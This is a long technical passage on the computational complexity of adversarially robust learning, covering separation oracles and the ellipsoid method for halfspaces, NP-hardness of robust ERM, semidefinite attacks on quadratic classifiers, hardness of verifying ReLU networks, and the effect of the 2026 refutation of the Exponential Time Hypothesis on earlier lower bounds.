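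A list of inequalities doesn't work when the hull has exponentially many corners or a curved boundary, so the general algorithm uses a separation oracle. Given x and z, the oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a vector c with c·z′ ≤ c·z for every z′ in U(x), which defines a hyperplane with U(x) on one side. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, the oracle checks whether z differs from x by more than r in any coordinate i. If so, it returns the unit vector for that coordinate, with the sign of zᵢ − xᵢ.

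The ellipsoid method uses such an oracle to search for a point in a convex set K. It starts with an ellipsoid that contains K and queries the oracle at the centre. If the centre lies outside K, the oracle's hyperplane rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. After on the order of n²b queries, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data, it has either found a point of K or shown that K is empty.

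Montasser and colleagues apply this method at two levels.

1. To evaluate w on an example (x, y), they search for a point in the intersection of U(x) and the halfspace where y(w·z) ≤ 0. Both sets are convex and have separation oracles. Any point in the intersection is a successful attack, and if the intersection is empty, w is robust on the example.
2. To find w, they search the set of robustly consistent weight vectors. It is convex, since the average of two robustly consistent vectors is robustly consistent. If the current w fails on example i, step 1 supplies an attack z_i with y_i(w·z_i) ≤ 0. Every solution w′ has y_i(w′·z_i) > 0, so z_i itself defines the separating hyperplane.

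The total time is polynomial in m, n and b. The second level resembles adversarial training, but each attack permanently excludes a region of weight vectors, so the search must end.

For ℓp balls and other translates of a symmetric convex set, the robust loss class has VC dimension at most n + 1, so one robust ERM call on a sample of order (n·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε gives an efficient proper learner. For arbitrary convex sets, both that bound and robust ERM can fail. But the dual VC dimension of halfspaces is of order n, so by the 2026 bagging theorem it is enough to take a vote over the predictors returned by order n + log(1/δ) calls. Halfspaces are therefore efficiently learnable in the realizable setting for every convex perturbation map with an efficient separation oracle, if the learner may output a vote.

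The oracle is also close to necessary. Montasser and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial-time procedure for evaluating the robust loss of halfspaces with a bias term into an approximate separation oracle for U(x), which may be wrong about points within a small distance η of the boundary of U(x). To test a point z, they search for a halfspace that labels all of U(x) +1 and z −1. The halfspaces that label all of U(x) +1 form a convex set, and evaluating the robust loss on (x, +1) tests whether a halfspace belongs to it. A known conversion turns these membership tests into approximate separation for that set, and the ellipsoid method then runs as before. The number of steps grows only with log(1/η). The result assumes that the robust loss can be evaluated, so it does not exclude a method that finds a robustly consistent halfspace without being able to check it.

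### Random label noise

A few wrong labels can make the linear program infeasible, but an efficient algorithm still exists if the errors are random. Suppose a halfspace w* with dual norm 1 has a margin above r on every clean example, and each label is then flipped independently with probability η < 1/2. The robust risk of w* is η, because w* fails on exactly the flipped examples.

Montasser and colleagues minimise a convex surrogate for the robust loss. On an example with margin t, it equals

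φ(t) = (1 − λ)(1 − t/r) if t ≤ r, and λ(1 − t/r) if t > r,

where λ is slightly larger than η. At λ = 0 this is the hinge loss, rescaled so that it reaches zero at margin r. The hinge loss handles noise badly, because a flipped example costs more the larger its clean margin is. With η = 0.1, its expected value rises at a rate of 0.1/r for margins beyond r, which penalises halfspaces for being right by a wide margin. A positive λ gives correctly labelled examples a compensating reward. At λ ≈ 0.1 the expected loss is nearly flat beyond r, but between −r and r it still falls at a rate of 0.72/r. Minimising it therefore pushes clean margins towards r.

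For inputs of ℓp norm at most 1, a form of stochastic gradient descent finds a w with robust risk at most η + ε in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η). The paper's main theorem is stated for the full radius r, but its proof controls the robust risk only at radius r/2. A remark improves this to (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0, so the guarantee is tolerant.

### Agnostic learning as a margin problem

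The compensation above relies on averaging over independent flips, but in the agnostic setting, the examples that the best halfspace misclassifies may follow any pattern.

For a w scaled to dual norm 1, the dual-norm formula gives

robust risk of w at radius r = Pr[ y(w·x) ≤ r ].

The right-hand side is the margin error of w, which learning theorists studied long before adversarial examples. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) use this equivalence to treat robust learning of halfspaces as agnostic learning with a margin. They assume that inputs have ℓp norm at most 1, so r is a fraction of the largest possible input norm.

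Robust ERM is difficult to compute because it must choose which examples to give up. In the earlier example, no halfspace is robust on all three points at r = 1.8, so robust ERM must give up the first or the second. Once this choice is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, but m examples have 2^m subsets. In low dimensions, there are fewer cases to check. Under ℓ∞ attack, the weights have 2^n possible sign patterns. For each pattern, each robust loss depends on which side of a hyperplane w lies, and m hyperplanes divide the space of weights into only about mⁿ regions. Exact minimisation therefore takes polynomial time for fixed n, but 1,000 examples with 10 coordinates may already give around 10³⁰ regions.

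No algorithm avoids such growth in general unless P equals NP. Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved in 1997 that even ordinary ERM for halfspaces is NP-hard to approximate. For every constant α, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples on which some halfspace errs on at most a fraction ε of the examples from samples on which every halfspace errs on more than a fraction αε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues carry this over to robust ERM at ℓ∞ radius 1/2 with a short reduction. They append the label y to each input as an extra coordinate, then add many copies of the input (1, …, 1, 0) with label +1. Let the absolute weights sum to 1. If the extra coordinate has weight above 1/2, the margin on the copies is below 1/2, and w fails on all of them. If its weight is at most 1/2, it contributes at most 1/2 to any margin. An original example can then exceed a margin of 1/2 only if the other weights classify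 it correctly without an adversary. In the other direction, the 1997 construction supplies good halfspaces with nonnegative weights. Scaling these weights to sum to 1/2 and giving the other half to the extra coordinate makes them robust on the same examples. (The margin on the copies is then exactly 1/2, a tie that the 2020 paper counts as correct for positive examples.)

Exact robust ERM at this radius is therefore NP-hard, and so is approximating its risk within any constant factor. Fast algorithms have to relax the radius as well.

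### An algorithm that guesses which examples to trust

Let R_r(w) be the robust risk of w at radius r, and R*_r the smallest such risk over all halfspaces. Diakonikolas and colleagues aim for a halfspace ŵ with

R_{(1−ν)r}(ŵ) ≤ (1 + κ)·R*_r + ε,

where ν and κ lie between 0 and 1. With r = 0.1, ν = κ = 0.1 and a best robust risk of 10%, the output must have a robust risk of at most 11% + ε at radius 0.09.

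The algorithm uses an online learner, which receives labelled examples one at a time and updates w after each. If some halfspace has margin above r on every example in the sequence, a learner with mistake bound M has a margin of (1 − ν)r or less on at most M examples when they arrive. A method by Gentile runs in polynomial time, with M of order p/(ν²r²) for ℓp attacks with 2 ≤ p < ∞ and of order log n/(ν²r²) for ℓ∞.

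Such a learner would go wrong if it received examples that the best halfspace itself misclassifies. The algorithm therefore guesses which examples are safe.

1. Start with an empty list of examples.
2. Run the online learner on the list to get w, and let T be the set of training examples on which w has margin at most (1 − ν)r.
3. If T is empty, return w. Otherwise return w with probability 1/2.
4. If the run continues, add a random member of T to the list and go back to step 2, for at most M + 1 rounds.

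An example is bad if the best halfspace w* has margin at most r on it, and good otherwise. If the current w misses the target, T is more than 1 + κ times as large as the set of bad examples, so a random member of T is good with probability at least κ/(1 + κ), which is at least κ/2. If all the guesses are good and no run stops early at a poor w, the online learner reaches a w that meets the target within M + 1 rounds, because it cannot make M + 1 mistakes on good examples.

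Each round succeeds with probability at least κ/4, so a whole run succeeds with probability at least (κ/4)^(M+1). Repeating the run about (4/κ)^(M+1) times and keeping the best w gives a reliable algorithm. For κ = 0.1 and M = 10, the guarantee requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ repetitions. The resulting bounds are as follows, with constant factors omitted from the sample sizes.

| Attack | Examples | Running time |
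|---|---|---|
| ℓp, 2 ≤ p < ∞ | p/(ε²ν²r²) | (1/κ)^O(p/(ν²r²)) · poly(n/ε) |
| ℓ∞ | log n/(ε²ν²r²) | n^O(log(1/κ)/(ν²r²)) · poly(1/ε) |

For fixed p, ν and κ, the time is exponential in 1/r² but polynomial in n. Under ℓ∞ attack, the mistake bound includes a factor of log n, so the time is n^O(1/r²). Both times are polynomial in n for a fixed radius, but the radii used in practice are small. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, 1/r² is about 1,016, so the ℓ∞ bound is too large to be useful.

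*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives an earlier algorithm for ℓ2 attacks. If w misses the target, the examples it gets wrong vary strongly in the direction of w* − w. The algorithm therefore guesses the projection of w* − w onto the main directions of variation among those examples, adds it to w and repeats. Its exponent is of order 1/(κr²) up to logarithmic factors, compared with log(1/κ)/r² for the 2020 method.

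Allowing a larger error lowers the exponent further. If the robust risk may be up to α times the best, the 2019 paper gives a proper learner with running time poly(n) · (1/ε)^O(1/(αr)²), again up to logarithms, so α = 10 divides the exponent by 100. Some improper learners take time exponential in only 1/r, but their sample sizes are also exponential in 1/r, and they bound only the ordinary error of their output.

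### Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Diakonikolas and colleagues matched their algorithms with lower bounds, but most of those bounds have been unsupported since October 2026. P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems but does not determine whether they can be solved in, say, 2^√N time rather than 2^N. For finer bounds, complexity theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT on N variables takes time at least 2^(cN).

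The hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3-SAT in time

2^O(N·log log N/√(log N)),

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. Both have proofs in the checking language Lean, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler argument.

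The 2020 lower bound for ℓ∞ assumes Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis than ETH. Gap-ETH states that exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly also makes this distinction, so the refutation of ETH refutes Gap-ETH too. It also refutes the randomised versions, since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one.

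Under Gap-ETH, for some small constant ν, no proper learner with an error factor of 1.5 under ℓ∞ attack runs in time f(1/r) · n^o(1/r²) · poly(1/ε) for any function f. The proof reduces from Label Cover, which asks for labels on k vertices of a graph that satisfy consistency constraints. The intended w puts weight 1/k on each chosen label. The examples group these weights and attach random signs to the groups. With a consistent assignment, the weights merge into fewer, larger groups, so typical margins are of order √(Δ/k) for a constant Δ > 1. Without one, the weights stay separate and typical margins are only of order √(1/k).

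The reduction is still correct. A learner that beat the bound would approximate Label Cover in time f(k) · n^o(k), which is much faster than trying all assignments. But the reason for thinking that no such algorithm exists no longer holds. The paper's conclusion that ℓ∞ attacks are provably harder than ℓp attacks with finite p depended on this bound, so it is no longer supported either.

The refutation does not give a faster learner. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. The new algorithm also does not improve on existing algorithms for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Speeding up robust ERM this way would require a compact translation of the learning problem into 3-SAT, whereas the lower bounds use translations from 3-SAT into the learning problem.

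The earlier ℓ2 bound, which assumed randomised ETH, was that every proper learner with a constant error factor needs time 2^((1/r)^(2−o(1))). This would have made the ℓ2 algorithms nearly optimal and proper learning slower than improper learning. This bound may be easier to repair. Its proof outline implies that a learner running in time 2^((1/r)^1.99) times a polynomial would solve the gap version of 3-SAT in time about 2^(N^0.995). The new algorithms are slower than that for very large N, so they do not contradict the weaker hypothesis that the gap version takes time 2^(N^(1−o(1))). But this hypothesis would be a new assumption about the same problem on which ETH failed.

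Several other hardness results do not depend on ETH. Some assume that NP differs from RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and it is needed because learners draw random samples.

| Attack | What the result excludes for proper learners | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | any constant error factor at exact radius 1/2, in time poly(n/ε) | P ≠ NP for a fixed sample, NP ≠ RP for learners | stands |
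| ℓ2 | error factor 1 in time poly(n, 1/ε, 1/r) | P ≠ NP | stands |
| ℓ2 | any constant error factor in time poly(n, 1/ε, 1/r) | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| ℓ2 | error factor 1 in time f(1/r) · poly(n, 1/ε) | hardness of k-Clique | not refuted |
| ℓ2 | any constant error factor in time below 2^((1/r)^(2−o(1))) | randomised ETH | support lost |
| ℓ∞ | error factor 1.5 at a slightly smaller radius, in time f(1/r) · n^o(1/r²) · poly(1/ε) | randomised Gap-ETH | support lost |

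Ben-David and Simon proved the second row's result in 2000. The third row shows that an ℓ2 learner cannot replace the exponential dependence on 1/r with a polynomial one unless NP equals RP. The result also applies to the relaxed target, because it rules out even learners whose output has a small ordinary error. The fourth row assumes that no algorithm finds k mutually connected vertices in a graph in time g(k) times a polynomial. ETH implies this assumption, so the failure of ETH removes one argument for the assumption but does not make it false. Diakonikolas and colleagues also stated a stronger version of the first row's result, with time exponential in a power of n/ε, but that version assumed ETH and has lost its support.

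For constant error factors under ℓ2 attack, the time needed for proper learning therefore lies between superpolynomial and exponential in 1/r². Diakonikolas and colleagues asked in 2020 whether their ℓ∞ bound could be proved under ETH instead of Gap-ETH, but that question no longer matters. Their other questions remain relevant: whether a much smaller test radius, such as r/10, allows a faster ℓ∞ learner, and whether improper learners can be significantly faster.

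## Quadratic classifiers and neural networks: hardness of exact robust ERM

Classifiers with curved boundaries generally have no counterpart to the dual-norm formula for halfspaces. Even computing the robust loss of one classifier on one example is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers and for neural networks with a single hidden layer.

### A cut problem inside the robust loss

A quadratic classifier, or degree-2 polynomial threshold function, outputs the sign of

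p(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j + Σ b_i x_i + c.

Ordinary realizable learning of these classifiers takes polynomial time. For a given x, p(x) is linear in the coefficients, so a linear program can find a quadratic classifier that fits the sample. A quadratic in n inputs has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 308,505 for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

In an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary minimises y·p(x + v) over all v whose coordinates lie between −r and r. The products v_i v_j make this difficult because the best change to one coordinate depends on the changes to the others.

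A graph of five points in a ring, with an edge between neighbours, shows the problem. A cut divides the points into two groups, and its size is the number of edges that join different groups. Consider the classifier

p(x) = c + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁

on the example x = 0 with label +1 and radius 1. With the other coordinates fixed, p is linear in each coordinate, so it takes its minimum at a corner of the cube [−1, 1]⁵. A corner assigns +1 or −1 to every point and so defines a cut. Each edge in the cut contributes −1 and each other edge +1, so a cut of size k gives p = c + 5 − 2k.

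The largest cut of the ring has four edges, for example at (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), so the lowest value of p is c − 3. The classifier is robust at 0 if c = 4 but not if c = 2. For a general graph with M edges and c = 2k − M − 1, an attack exists exactly when some cut has at least k edges. Deciding this is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. The fast gradient sign method does not help here because the gradient of p at 0 is zero.

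### Efficient learning at a smaller radius

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, give an efficient algorithm that, with high probability, either finds an attack of size at most γr or certifies that no attack of size r exists, where γ is of order √(log n).

The algorithm replaces each number v_i by a vector u_i of length at most r, and each product v_i v_j by the inner product of u_i and u_j. One more vector, of length 1, handles the linear terms. This gives a semidefinite program, solvable in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Numbers are a special case of vectors, so the vector solution is at least as damaging as any real attack, and if it leaves the label unchanged, the classifier is robust.

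Otherwise, the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers by projecting them onto a random Gaussian vector. The projection preserves the products on average, so the expected damage equals that of the vector solution. A single draw does at least as well with constant probability. But each v_i is now Gaussian with standard deviation up to r, and the largest of n such numbers is typically of order r√(log n), so the radius grows.

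On the ring, the best vectors make an angle of 144 degrees with their neighbours, and the sum over the edges is 5·cos 144°, or about −4.05, while the true minimum is −3. At c = 4, the program therefore cannot certify the classifier, even though it is robust. The smallest real attack on this classifier has radius √(4/3), about 1.15.

Awasthi and colleagues learn a classifier by combining this attack algorithm with the ellipsoid method, which works here as it does for halfspaces because p(z) is linear in the coefficients. The learner runs the attack algorithm at radius r/γ. Any attack it finds has size at most r and rules out a region of coefficients. If some quadratic classifier is robust on the whole sample at radius r, the learner finds one that is robust at radius r/γ.

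They take the sample size from Cullina and colleagues' theorem on halfspaces, treating a quadratic classifier as a halfspace over products of coordinates. That theorem requires all perturbation sets to be translates of one convex set, and they no longer are after the change of coordinates. A sample of polynomial size is still enough, because the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at most of order n³. The minimum of a quadratic function over a cube is at a point determined by one of the cube's 3ⁿ faces, so each robust loss depends on the signs of roughly n·3ⁿ polynomials in about n²/2 coefficients. The VC bound then follows from a standard bound on the number of sign patterns.

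### From a hard loss to a hard learning problem

Learning can be easy even when the robust loss of some classifiers is hard to compute. On the ring example, a learner can ignore p and return the constant classifier +1. A proof that learning is hard needs further examples that force the learner to use a particular polynomial.

The proof for the full radius r adds an input coordinate z and uses sign(z − p(x)) as its target, where p(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j has no squared terms. It picks random points on the surface z = p(x), far from the origin. For each point, it places a positive example above the surface and a negative example below, so that their perturbation balls touch at that point. The balls must be open so that they do not overlap where they touch. A quadratic classifier that is robust on both examples must be zero at the touching point. With more than (n + 1)² pairs, only multiples of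 z − p(x) meet all these conditions.

The last example is (0, r + r²β) with label +1. The target is robust at this example exactly when p stays below β at every corner of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. For the ring, p is minus the sum over the edges, and its largest value is 3. Deciding whether some quadratic classifier is robust on the whole sample is therefore NP-hard.

Repeating the last example many times and adding more pairs extends the result to constant error. Awasthi and colleagues fix an ε below 1/4 and prove that, unless NP equals the randomised class RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish distributions on which some quadratic classifier has zero robust risk from those on which every quadratic classifier has robust risk above ε.

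This rules out an algorithm that either returns a robust classifier or correctly reports that none exists, but not a learner that only has to succeed when one exists. On these samples, such a learner could find the points where the balls touch and solve linear equations for the target. The distinction doesn't matter in ordinary learning, where one can quickly check whether the output fits the sample, but here checking whether the output fits robustly is itself the hard problem.

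A small change to the weights gives a hardness result for proper agnostic learners. The new distribution puts half of its probability on copies of the last example and half on the pairs. If p stays below β, a learner with excess risk under 1/4 must return a multiple of the target, because it has to be right on more than (n + 1)² complete pairs. If p exceeds β somewhere, the target fails on half of the distribution, while the constant classifier +1 fails on only a quarter, so the learner must return a different classifier. Its output therefore shows whether p exceeds β. The same argument shows that exact robust ERM on arbitrary samples is hard.

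### How far the radius must shrink

A second reduction in the 2019 paper allows the learner a smaller radius. It starts from a gap version of the quadratic problem, which is to decide whether the maximum of p over the corners is below s or above ηs, for some factor η > 1. The amount by which a perturbation can change a quadratic's value grows with the square of the radius, so a gap of η in the maximum becomes a gap of order √η in the radius. No efficient algorithm can therefore distinguish samples on which some quadratic classifier is robust at radius r from samples on which none is robust even at radius r·√(50/η).

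The theorem assumes only NP ≠ RP and leaves η open, but the values of η that make it useful need a stronger assumption. Arora, Berger and colleagues (2005) proved in *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs* that, for some unspecified constant a > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the maximum within a factor of order (log n)^a, unless every problem in NP has a deterministic algorithm with running time n^(log³ n). Covering randomised learners requires the further assumption that some problem in NP has no randomised algorithm with that running time. Under P ≠ NP alone, they cite hardness only for factors below 13/11, which is too small for the reduction because it needs η above 50 before it excludes any shrinkage.

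Shrinking the radius by a factor of order √(log n) makes learning tractable, but a factor below order (log n)^(a/2) is not enough for an algorithm that must also report failure. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this result, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far slower than n^(log³ n).

The printed proof has a gap. Its examples force each coefficient of the learned polynomial to lie between about a quarter of and twice its intended value. When the coefficients have mixed signs, shrinking the positive ones and enlarging the negative ones can reduce the maximum by much more than a constant factor. Examples placed farther out and relatively closer to the surface would narrow this range, which appears to repair the argument.

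### Attacking and certifying ReLU networks

The same cut problem appears in networks with the activation ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that |x_i − x_j| equals ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i). Summed over the edges of a graph, this function has a maximum over [0, 1]ⁿ equal to the size of the largest cut. For the ring, a network with ten hidden units can compute

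f(x) = 3.5 − Σ |x_i − x_j|.

It outputs +1 at the centre (½, …, ½), and an attack of radius ½ succeeds because the ring has a cut of four edges.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ distance of an input is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. It belongs to NP because the adversarial example is itself a short proof: one runs the network on it and compares the labels. (They assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits.)

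The hardness proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in a network that treats each coordinate above ½ as "true" and every other coordinate as "false". The network outputs 1 if the formula is satisfied and 0 otherwise, except that it always outputs 0 at the centre of the cube. An attack of radius ½ from the centre can reach every assignment, so it succeeds exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Certifying robustness is the opposite question. It belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, because a single adversarial example proves that a network is not robust. Certification is also coNP-complete, so every robust network would have a short proof of robustness only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

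Results from 2025 and 2026 show that several natural restrictions don't remove this hardness. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider networks with few inputs. One can maximise a ReLU network's output by examining each region where the network is linear, but a network with 100 hidden units and 10 inputs can have about 2 × 10¹³ regions. They prove that approximating the maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Under the same k-Clique hardness assumption used for halfspaces, they also show that no algorithm can confine the exponential part of the running time to a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. They made a stronger claim, that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal, but it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is no longer supported.

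NP-hardness can also arise with narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it at width 4 when the same small network is applied many times in a row.

Random noise in the weights does not make exact verification easy in general either. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias of a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. The gap between safe and unsafe networks grows in proportion to m, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network with such noise. The networks are still worst cases before the noise is added, so the theorem does not establish how hard trained networks usually are to verify.

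### Robust training as an exists-for-all problem

In robust training, we must decide whether there exist parameters such that, for all perturbations, the network gives the right label. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, if both quantified objects have short descriptions and a computer can check the final condition in polynomial time. The class contains NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than both.

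Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether some valid parameters make a ReLU network robust at a single input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Their reduction splits the variables of a logical formula between the parameters and the input. Take the formula

(a or b) and (a or not b),

where a is a parameter and b is an input. If a is true, the formula holds for every b. The network then outputs 1 everywhere except at the centre of the cube, so it is not robust there. If a is false, no b satisfies the formula, and the network always outputs 0. Robust parameters exist exactly when some setting of the parameter variables makes the formula false for every input.

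Even a perfect attack that took no time would therefore not make robust training easy in the worst case, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For quadratic classifiers, by contrast, the ellipsoid method can find a robustly consistent classifier in polynomial time given a perfect attack.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some perturbation change the label? | exists z | NP-complete |
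| Is the label constant on the ball? | for all z | coNP-complete |
| Do some valid finite-precision parameters make it constant? | exists θ, for all z | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

### How well the theorem fits robust ERM

The theorem's main condition needs a correction. As written, it requires only that *if* the parameters θ are valid, the network is constant on the ball. Any invalid θ would satisfy this, so the question would be trivial. The appendix proofs require θ to be valid *and* the network to be constant, which is clearly the intended meaning.

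Constancy is also weaker than correctness, since a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball counts as robust. In the hard instances, however, the network outputs 0 at the centre for every valid θ, so constancy and robust correctness are equivalent if the example has label 0. The theorem therefore covers the robust ERM problem of deciding whether some member of a class has zero robust loss on one example.

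However, the class is unusual. The validity test allows only the values 0 and 1 for certain parameters, and all the other weights are fixed. Without these restrictions, the single-example problem would be trivial, because one could set the output weights to zero and adjust the biases to get a constant network with the right label. The network also depends on the formula, whereas learning theory usually fixes a class, or one class for each input size, before considering samples. The theorem therefore proves that robust ERM is hard over classes that a restricted network can describe, but it does not prove that training all the weights of a standard architecture is hard.

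With unrestricted real weights, the problem may not belong to Σ₂ᴾ. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies the related task of changing some of a network's parameters so that its output meets a specification on every input in a region. If the new values come from a finite grid, this task is in Σ₂ᴾ. For real values, Wurm places it only in the corresponding class for polynomial formulas over the real numbers, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another, which makes the conditions on them polynomial instead of linear. Wurm conjectures that both versions are complete for their classes.

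Training a neural network can be hard even without the inner maximisation. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a proof by Goel and colleagues that ordinary training is NP-hard for ReLU networks without hidden neurons. According to *Why ReLU?* (2026), ordinary training with one hidden layer and infinite precision is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. These results apply to robust ERM because it reduces to ordinary training when U(x) contains only x.

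Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence that avoids robust training. At prediction time, it runs an exact attack on the input and rejects the input if the attack succeeds within radius r. If an adversary moves x to some z within distance r and changes the predicted label, then x is an adversarial example for z, so the defence rejects z. Each prediction requires solving an NP-hard problem, but deciding whether an attack with a larger radius can evade the check is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The defence is only useful if the classifier is robust on most inputs, since otherwise it rejects too many.

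### What inexact inner maximisation does to the objective

In practice, learners replace the exact inner maximum with either an attack or a certificate. An attack counts an error only when it finds a damaging perturbation, and a certificate counts one whenever it cannot prove that none exists. For every classifier and example,

attack loss ≤ robust loss ≤ certificate loss.

The left inequality can be strict even for simple quadratics. For example, let p(x) be 8 plus the sum of x_i x_j over the 12 edges of a cube, with one coordinate for each of the 8 corners. Some cut contains all 12 edges, so an attack of radius 1 on the example 0 can lower p to −4. But projected gradient descent can get stuck at a cut of 8 edges, where p is still 4. At this cut every corner has two neighbours in the other group and one in its own, so moving any single coordinate inward from ±1 raises p. The attack loss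 is then 0 although the robust loss is 1. The ring at c = 4 has the opposite error, since the semidefinite certificate gives a loss of 1 for a robust classifier.

These errors affect which classifier the learner selects. Minimising the attack loss favours classifiers on which the attack fails, whether because they are robust or because the attack gets stuck. The minimum attack loss is a lower bound on the best empirical robust risk in H, but gives no upper bound on the robust risk of the classifier returned. Minimising the certificate loss does give such an upper bound, but it favours classifiers that are easy to certify and may reject a better one whose certificate is loose.

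If we count an error whenever the two-radius algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues finds an attack, the resulting loss lies between the robust loss at radius r and the robust loss at radius γr, apart from a small probability of failure. Tolerant learning uses the same kind of comparison between two radii.

They also adapted the semidefinite method to networks with one hidden layer, though without a comparable general guarantee. They tested it on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units that had been adversarially trained with projected gradient descent at radius 0.3. The new attack succeeded on 297 of 300 test images where projected gradient descent had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 (about 30%) where it had failed. Robust error measured with projected gradient descent alone was therefore too low. Each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds to solve, which is far too slow for the inner loop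 of training.

Marro and Lombardi found smaller errors when they combined several attacks. They ran six standard attacks plus random noise on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. They compared its distance with the exact minimum distance computed by a mixed-integer solver, for 18 combinations of architecture and training method.

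| Attack settings | Mean overestimate, MNIST | Mean overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Balanced (faster) | 4.65% | 2.04% |

Overestimating an image's distance changes its robust loss at radius r only if the true distance is at most r and the estimate is above r. With errors of a few per cent, this affects only images whose true distance is just below r. A linear function of the estimated distance also explained about 99% of the variation in the true distance, so one can largely correct for the errors.

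The two experiments differ in network size as well as in the number of attacks. The networks in the second had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, compared with more than 800,000 weights in the first, because the exact solver could not handle larger ones. The comparison still took about 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the cases in which the solver failed to establish the exact minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Attacks may do worst on these cases, so the averages could understate the error even for small networks.

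## Problems with no efficient robust learner of any kind

An NP-hardness proof for robust ERM shows that finding the best member of a fixed class is hard, but a learner may still be efficient if it returns something else. Cryptography provides a stronger kind of hardness. Under standard assumptions, there are classification problems for which an efficient robust classifier exists and a modest sample contains enough information to identify it, but no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can produce a classifier that withstands even a one-bit change to the input.

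### Why a hard minimisation need not mean hard learning

Even in ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, ERM can be hard for a class that is easy to learn. One example is the class of 3-term DNF formulas. Each formula is an "or" of three terms, and each term is an "and" of literals (variables or their negations). Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding a 3-term DNF formula that fits a given sample is NP-hard. But multiplying out such a formula turns it into an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most three literals. A learner that can return any formula of this form, which is a larger class, can easily fit the sample by keeping every clause that no positive example violates. There are only about n³ possible clauses on n variables, so a polynomial sample is enough.

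If robust ERM over H is NP-hard, then H has no efficient proper agnostic robust learner unless NP equals RP. Suppose such a learner exists. Given m examples, we can train it on samples drawn uniformly from them, with ε set below 1/m. With high probability, it returns a classifier in H whose empirical robust risk is within ε of the minimum. Empirical robust risks are multiples of 1/m, so this classifier attains the minimum. The learner therefore solves an NP-hard problem efficiently with high probability, which implies that NP equals RP.

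If a task has no efficient robust learner of any kind, then robust ERM is hard over every suitable class. A class is suitable if it contains a robust classifier for each version of the task, its members are fast to evaluate, and robust ERM over it needs only polynomially many examples to learn. The last condition holds whenever the VC dimension v of the robust loss class is polynomial. Even if v is infinite, robust ERM is still hard when d and d* are polynomial, because an efficient robust ERM algorithm could be turned into an efficient learner by majority vote.

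Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples in the worst case, up to constants, so any further obstacle to robust learning in this setting must be computational. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) had earlier shown that, for a broad set of tasks, an exponential-time algorithm can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists. The paper also constructs a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly in the statistical query model, where a learner receives approximate averages over the distribution but never individual examples. That model excludes some useful algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, which learns parity functions from individual examples. Later separations cover every polynomial-time algorithm but rely on cryptographic assumptions.

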